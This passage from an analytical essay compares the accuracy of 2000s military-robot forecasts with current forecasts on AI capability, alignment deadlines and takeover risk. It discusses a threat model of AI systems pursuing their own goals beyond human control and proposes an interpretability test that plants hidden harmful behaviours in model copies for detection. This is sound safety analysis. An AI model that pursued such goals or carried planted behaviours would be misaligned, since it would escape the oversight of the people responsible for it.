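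Hardly any of the forecasters made their dates depend on a war, though Russell did in his estimate for a wartime crash programme.

Speakers' interests explain only some of the errors. Zeng worked for an arms company and expected autonomous weapons too soon, while the Russian ambassador opposed a treaty and said they were far off. But Human Rights Watch and Finkelstein both gave later dates than we would expect from their interests. Nearly every speaker had some interest, so there is no disinterested group to compare them with.

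Weak incentives for accuracy may matter more, since people who don't expect anyone to check their predictions have little reason to choose dates carefully. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that many long-range forecasting exercises had no concrete plan for checking the results.

### How earlier studies compare

The 24 percent success rate looks much worse than the results of Kott and Perconti. In their study, ten US Army scientists rated the accuracy of 81 forecasts from the 1990s on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the mean was 0.76. Forecasts about information technology, such as sensors and networks, averaged 0.87, while those about physical technology, such as vehicles and weapons, averaged 0.65.

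Their rule is lenient, because one tested, marketed or experimental system in any developed country was enough, regardless of how many systems an army had or whether it could rely on them. Six of the eight scientists who graded the prediction "A tank (or gun, or mortar) will operate unmanned" gave it full marks, although no army had a regiment of unmanned tanks.

The scorers removed the forecasters' hedges, so a cautious "perhaps" counted as much as a firm prediction. This was harsh on authors whose guesses failed but generous to those whose guesses succeeded.

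The scientists graded only technologies that someone had predicted, so missing an important invention did not lower a forecaster's score. Kott and Perconti say this may be a far more profound limitation than the difficulty of interpreting vague statements. Under their method, a forecaster would get credit for correctly predicting better radar and lose none for failing to foresee software that draws up target lists.

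Other studies also found that information technology is easier to predict. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 forecasts that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 for the rest of the century. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than about half of those in other fields. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers, and the worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years.

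About 45 percent of Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts came true. They had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts, as Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. If they meant that they expected that many to come true, they were far too confident.

The score cards offer hardly any test of whether forecasts about information technology and physical technology differ, because one of the two clearest computing forecasts succeeded and the other failed. Robots also belong to both groups, since they need software and a body. *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (O'Hanlon, 2018) reviews O'Hanlon's own predictions from 2000 for 29 kinds of military technology. He had expected revolutionary change only in computer hardware and software, high change in robotics, and modest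 or moderate change in most major parts of vehicles, aircraft and ships. He judged these estimates mostly correct, but in another 2018 paper for Brookings, a Washington think tank, he concluded that he should have predicted radical change in robotics too. At least one well-known forecaster therefore underestimated robots in 2000, the same year that Congress asked for too much from them.

(O'Hanlon's verdict isn't fully independent of Kott and Perconti's, because his book from 2000 supplied more of their statements than any other source.)

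### Stricter rules about dates

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used a stricter rule that required the event to happen close to the predicted year. According to Kott and Perconti, 14 percent of forecasts more than ten years ahead passed, compared with 38 to 39 percent of shorter-term ones.

That 14 percent may not be typical of long-range forecasts. At Muehlhauser's request, Mullins (2018), a member of the same team, did a follow-up study using much the same rule. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* covered 423 forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that between 33 and 37 percent succeeded, whatever the horizon. Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded most often, at 49 percent. Those based on expert opinion succeeded only 17 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 21 percent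 for random guesses. Muehlhauser doubts the estimate for guessing, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the comparison with chance.

Mullins also found that long-term forecasts were equally likely to be too early or too late. This is compatible with the 13 early dates and one late date in the score cards, because Mullins could measure timing errors only for events that had happened, which was 236 of the 423, and the completed events in the score cards also give no sign of excessive optimism.

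Two predictions show how much the rule decides:

| Prediction | Grade on its score card | Kott and Perconti's rule | Fye and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng, 2018: lethal autonomous weapons commonplace by 2025 | Date too early | Entirely true | Undecided until the end of 2027 |
| Human Rights Watch, 2012: autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years | Met | Entirely true | Failed |

Kott and Perconti would ignore "commonplace" and ask whether such a weapon existed, and a drone with an autonomous mode was in use in Libya by 2020. The score card keeps Zeng's word, so he was wrong in 2025. Fye and colleagues allow an error of 30 percent of the horizon, which for a seven-year forecast is

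0.3 × 7 = 2.1 years

so Zeng has from 2023 to 2027. For a forecast that gives a range, Mullins takes the range itself as the test. Human Rights Watch's range runs from 2032 to 2042, and an event in 2020 falls well outside it.

Of the 21 settled predictions that something would happen, only Shoemaker's and Anderson's clearly pass the stricter rule. The open letter and the brain-speed processor might pass, depending on which year counts, and Zeng's weapons and the British swarms could still arrive in time. The success rate is therefore between 10 and 29 percent. Fye and colleagues' 14 percent falls within that range, but with so few cases the agreement is weak evidence.

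### Did people keep choosing the same distance?

Sceptics sometimes joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested this on 95 predictions and found that 34 (36 percent) named a date 16 to 25 years ahead. The paper suggested that forecasters choose this range because such a prediction makes their work sound relevant but won't be proved wrong during their careers.

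Their paper also wrongly concluded that experts and non-experts predicted alike. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the pair had misread a spreadsheet column. They thought it recorded whether each person was an expert, but it recorded how that person reached a prediction. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post of the same title. Armstrong then counted the data again by profession and found that AI researchers, researchers on general AI and futurists still tended to choose dates 10 to 25 years ahead, although the data were sparse.

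The predictions about weapons and machine ethics cluster at a shorter horizon. Thirty-two of the 51 have a horizon that can be expressed in years, taking the midpoint of any range as Armstrong and Sotala did. Thirteen of these are for eight to 12 years ahead, including nine for about ten years. Three are for exactly 15 years ahead, and only four are for 16 to 25 years.

Ten years is a round number, but it also suited the people predicting autonomous weapons, because a defence department can plan and budget a programme over a decade. Many of their dates came from such plans. Nobody had a budget or test schedule for human-level AI, so its forecasters had less to tie them to a nearer date. They may also have chosen 20 years to avoid embarrassment. The defence planners were less cautious, and their dates passed while people still remembered them.

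### Selection, dependence and wording

Famous predictions can differ widely from the typical opinion of their time. Muehlhauser describes a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in which 42 percent thought human-level machines were more than 50 years away, and only 27 percent expected them within 20 years. The quotations people remember from that period are much more optimistic.

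Many predictions also share a source or an outcome. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the 65 AI forecasts in one collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, or a single series of interviews. In the score cards, the 21 settled predictions that something would happen depend on only about 11 separate outcomes. Ten of the misses concern either the American combat jet or the American army's ground robots, and three of the five successes depend on the arrival of drones that choose their own targets. Counted by outcome, three of 11 came true, or 27 percent. That is close to the 24 percent for individual predictions, but it is based on about half as many cases.

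Vague wording makes the results even less certain. Besides the 21 predictions that can't be scored at all, eight of the 25 settled ones would get a different grade under another reasonable reading. Of the 21 settled predictions that something would happen, only two came true if every doubtful reading goes against the speakers, and eight if every one goes in their favour.

Almost none of the speakers said how confident they were. A forecaster who is right a quarter of the time has done well if he gave each prediction a 25 percent chance, but badly if he was nearly certain of each. The Pentagon's "probably" in 2002 suggests more than an even chance, but most of the others gave only a date.

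## What the record implies for present forecasts about alignment

When people between 2000 and 2019 predicted something too early, it typically took at least twice as long as they had allowed. Doubling the time in every present forecast about AI would be too simple, because present statements include dates for dangerous capabilities, targets for solving alignment and estimates of risk, and a delay would mean something different for each. People would have more time to prepare if superhuman AI came late, but a late solution to alignment might mean living with dangerous AI before they could control it.

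### Dates for dangerous capability

The best-known dated forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and far surpasses people by the end of 2027. Early in 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on quantitative measures at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which corresponds to a timing ratio of

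1 / 0.65 ≈ 1.5

At that pace, the scenario's 33 months would have stretched to 51 and ended in mid-2029.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecast dates slightly earlier and reported somewhat more confidence. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

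Their main reason was a report by the evaluation group METR on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. In August, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

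METR also publishes a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time skilled people need to do the task. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR reported that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months, and extrapolated that in under five years AI would independently complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

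Progress then seems to have sped up. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The best model METR had measured by then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor came out two and a half months after it and reached about 12 hours, while the seven-month trend would have given only

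5 × 2^(2.5/7) ≈ 6.4 hours

By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 12-hour figure was rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

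### Targets for solving alignment

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Superintelligence means AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use many copies of it to work out how to align stronger systems. OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

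Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, explained the date in the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan 2023). He wanted a goal that was ambitious but felt achievable, and that would still be useful if AI advanced very fast. He said the team should have a good idea of which techniques would work by mid-2025, and should have mostly finished the automated researcher by mid-2026. If it missed the final deadline, OpenAI would have to tell the public.

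The team didn't last long enough to reach either milestone. OpenAI disbanded it after ten months, in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left, and reassigned the remaining 25 or so people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to the promised share and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips. One of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or almost nothing until the last year.

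Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a narrower target in April 2025 in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which argues for research into what happens inside AI models. The company's goal, as quoted in VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, is that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Meeting it would not solve alignment, since finding a problem doesn't fix it, but developers would know more about the models they release.

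### Estimates of risk

The most prominent recent warning came from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes the true figure is lower because governments may intervene.

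A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he described the risk of a takeover within a single year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10 percent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if they didn't slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he cited METR's findings and hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

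One year without a takeover would hardly help to choose between 10 percent and 1 percent. A forecaster who said 10 percent gave that outcome a 90 percent chance, and one who said 1 percent gave it 99 percent, so it favours the second forecaster by a factor of only

0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

And if a takeover did happen, there might be nobody left to do the grading.

Surveys draw on more people but mostly cover other topics. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) expected AI to have a bigger impact by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier. Impact can be good or bad, so this doesn't test Christiano's numbers. Short-term forecasts about the industry are easier to check. The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes about ten predictions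 each year for the next twelve months. Of the 69 it has graded, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed.

### The argument for correcting present forecasts

The argument from the old predictions to the new ones needs three premises:

1. Past forecasts erred in a regular way, by naming dates that were too early.
2. Present forecasts about AI and alignment resemble them.
3. Forecasts that resemble each other need the same correction.

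The first premise holds mainly for large American military machines. The Russian ambassador's forecast about autonomous weapons already predicted too late a date, so the same correction would have made it less accurate.

The case for the second premise rests mainly on similar wording. Present statements about alignment mix targets, warnings and forecasts as the earlier predictions did, and many have equally vague thresholds.

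| Statement | Kind | Deadline | Threshold | Judge | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026: superhuman AI researcher | Forecast, if nobody slows down | End of 2027 | A company would prefer it to the best human team | None named | Open |
| METR, 2025: AI does software tasks of days or weeks | Forecast from a trend | Before March 2030 | "A large fraction" of tasks | None named | Open |
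| OpenAI, 2023: superintelligence alignment | Target | July 2027 | Convincing evidence of a solution | Machine learning and safety researchers | Open |
| Amodei, 2025: interpretability | Target | "By 2027" | "Reliably", "most" problems | None named | Open |
| Christiano, 2026: AI takeover | Warning | November 2029 | People can't stop the AI systems | None named | Open |

Alignment may also be solved in an unexpected way, just as machines unexpectedly acquired moral judgement from text prediction. Leike expected a real solution to be quite different from the methods of 2023. He hoped it might include mathematical guarantees, but thought nobody knew what it would look like.

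AI companies can release software to millions of people in a day, whereas an army has to buy a fleet of vehicles before it can use a new ability. This difference weakens the comparison between AI and military robots, but more for capabilities than for alignment. The superalignment team depended on managers for chips, much as the army's robots depended on Congress and the Pentagon for money, and neither got enough.

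The new forecasts in the table also have shorter horizons, of one to five years, while the old horizons clustered around ten. About 48 percent of the State of AI Report's one-year predictions came true, compared with 24 percent of the old predictions that something would happen. The topics and grading rules differ, so the shorter horizon can't explain the whole gap.

Present forecasters can use measured trends, though trends have misled people before. In 2002 the Pentagon extrapolated processor speeds and expected chips that never came. In the recent surprises, progress outpaced the trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures on how well 13 of its models predict text from the company's codebase. The error on this test fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. A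 forecaster who extended three years of steady data in January 2026 could have been badly wrong about the rest of the year.

The time-horizon trend is more robust, but it is easy to misread. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in several ways, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent. However, a plausible error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that equal steps on METR's scale aren't equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

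A bigger question is whether METR's trend applies to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is consistent with METR's caveat in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

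That limitation matters especially for alignment. Leike divided alignment research into running experiments, which he expected AI to learn anyway, and deciding which experiments are worth running. METR's latest results fit this division. Models did very well on tasks with checkable answers, but when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So the best-measured trend mostly tracks the first kind of work.

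The biggest difference from the old record is that AI now speeds up AI research, whereas drones never helped to design their successors. If METR's estimate is right, a forecaster who assumes the historical pace will predict dates that are too late, and the military record can't be used to estimate how large the error will be. It is less clear whether alignment research speeds up as much. Leike thought it would gain more than other AI research, because fewer people work on it and automation would add proportionally more labour. Christiano also hopes that AI systems will find a solution, but he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence.

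The third premise fails even where the resemblance is good. A correction has to be stable to be useful, and the AI Futures Project's grades of its own scenario were not stable. In February the group combined many measures and judged the scenario too fast by a factor of 1.5. By November it judged one important part too slow, but that grade covered only AI's contribution to research speed. Anyone who applied the February ratio would have been moving dates later while the group was moving them earlier.

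### Multiplying the superalignment target

A worked example shows what goes wrong. Five of the military targets have timing ratios: at least 1.4, 1.7, 2.0, 2.6 and 3.0. The median is 2.0. OpenAI allowed four years, so the corrected time is

4 × 2.0 = 8 years

and the corrected date is July 2031. The lowest ratio gives early 2029 and the highest July 2035.

All five ratios are lower bounds that grow every year the targets go unmet, so these dates are not the estimates they appear to be. At the end of 2016 the ratios would have been about 0.7, 1.1, 1.2, 1.6 and 1.8, and the same calculation would have predicted that alignment would be solved in spring 2028. The three extra years come entirely from the American armed forces' failure to field robots and combat drones between 2016 and 2026, which has nothing to do with alignment.

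Four of the five targets also concern American combat aircraft, so the median mostly describes one troubled programme.

Doubling both horizons reverses the order of events. OpenAI's deadline for alignment, July 2027, falls about half a year before the end of 2027, the latest date in the forecast by Lifland and colleagues for a superhuman researcher. Doubling moves alignment to July 2031 but the superhuman researcher only to about February 2029, which makes alignment more than two years too late. The order reverses only because OpenAI set its target in 2023 and the forecast dates from November 2026, so doubling adds four years to the target and just over one year to the forecast.

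Leike also tied his target to the progress of AI, which a fixed multiplier doesn't account for. He said the project could take longer if models weren't good enough to do alignment research by 2027, because the problem would be less urgent, and that the plan would have to change if AI advanced faster.

The goal of making a third of Future Combat Systems' vehicles unmanned is probably the closest match in the military record to OpenAI's target. The Pentagon cancelled that programme, so the goal has no timing ratio. OpenAI's target has slightly better prospects because other researchers could still meet it without the original team. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, let alone something stronger. It would be reasonable to expect OpenAI to miss the deadline because of the state of alignment research and the fate of the team, but the timing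 ratio adds almost nothing to that evidence.

### Lessons that carry over

The old record is more useful as a guide to reading forecasts than as a source of numbers.

Targets should be judged separately from forecasts. OpenAI wrote that it was "not guaranteed to succeed", so missing its 2027 target would be weak evidence about its foresight. The resources behind a target are often more informative than its date. In 2009 the Pentagon's budget for ground robots was far too small for the one-third goal. An outsider could have seen a similar shortfall at OpenAI by early 2024 if the company had published its refusals to provide computing power.

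A forecast also needs a threshold and someone to judge whether it has been met. OpenAI did better than most, because a footnote to its announcement says that a solution must convince "the machine learning and safety community". But it didn't say how to measure the community's opinion, and researchers who disagree about alignment now may still disagree in 2027. Leike most feared this kind of disagreement, where a system is probably safe but a few experts are still unsure, and a company loses a fortune each week it waits. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project, offers a practical model by listing, for each prediction in the scenario, the evidence on both sides, a status, and what would change that status.

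Capability, adoption and institutions are best forecast one at a time. Christiano's numbers can partly be taken apart this way. Suppose that a takeover requires superintelligence, which has a one in three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slows down. A 10 percent risk of takeover would then mean that the chance of losing control, once superintelligence exists, is

0.10 / 0.33 ≈ 0.3

Christiano's figure for a race without precautions was significantly above 10 percent, so the chance he has in mind must be higher than 0.3. If no takeover happens by November 2027, we will learn more from checking the separate parts of the forecast than from checking the total. Superintelligence may not have arrived, developers may have slowed down, or people may have kept control of superintelligence, and each would call for a different correction to his views. Adoption also needs its own forecast because,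 judging by Naam's figures, what a model can do in a test can differ greatly from what it does for a company.

Finally, a forecast should leave open what form the outcome takes, unless the form itself matters to the forecaster. For example, a forecast about whether developers can catch a deceptive model generally shouldn't require that they do it by examining the model's internal workings.

### Amodei's target, rewritten

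Amodei's interpretability goal is a good candidate for rewriting because it is important, close and nearly impossible to grade. "By 2027" could mean the end of 2026 or the end of 2027. "Most model problems" assumes that somebody has a full list of them. OpenAI's superalignment plan suggests a way round this, which is to train models with deliberate faults and see whether the tools find them. A version that could be scored might read:

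> By December 31, 2027, an independent testing body will take 80 copies of Anthropic's most capable public model and plant a different harmful behaviour in each of 40 of them. Five teams will examine all 80 copies using only tools that read the model's internal activity. For at least 26 of the 40 planted behaviours, four or more teams will correctly describe the behaviour. No team will raise a false alarm on more than two of the 40 unaltered copies.

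The requirement that four teams out of five agree stands in for "reliably", and 26 out of 40 stands in for "most". A bare majority of 21 would be too easy to reach by luck. If the tools could reliably find only half of such behaviours, they would still reach 21 about 44 percent of the time, but they would reach 26 only about 4 percent of the time. The limit on false alarms stops a team from succeeding by reporting every model as dangerous. (An unaltered copy may have real faults of its own, so the testing body would have to check each alarm before calling it false.)

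The ability to detect these behaviours could arrive in an unexpected form. To allow for that, a sixth team could look for the same behaviours only by questioning the models and watching what they do. If it found as many as the other teams, the ability would have arrived without interpretability, and a second forecast could cover detection by any method. A third forecast would be needed for whether Anthropic would hold back a model that failed such a test, because that question is about an institution.

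The rewritten version is a forecast, so it also needs a probability, which Amodei's target didn't have. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70 percent scores 0.09 if the teams succeed and 0.49 if they fail. Saying 50 percent scores 0.25 either way, so a more confident forecast does better only if it favors the actual outcome.

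The test would still be easier than the real task in one respect, because the testing body knows which faults it planted, while training might produce kinds that nobody thought to plant. Passing would show that the tools can find known kinds of fault. A company could then fairly claim to have met the rewritten target even though it wouldn't know how many unknown kinds remain.
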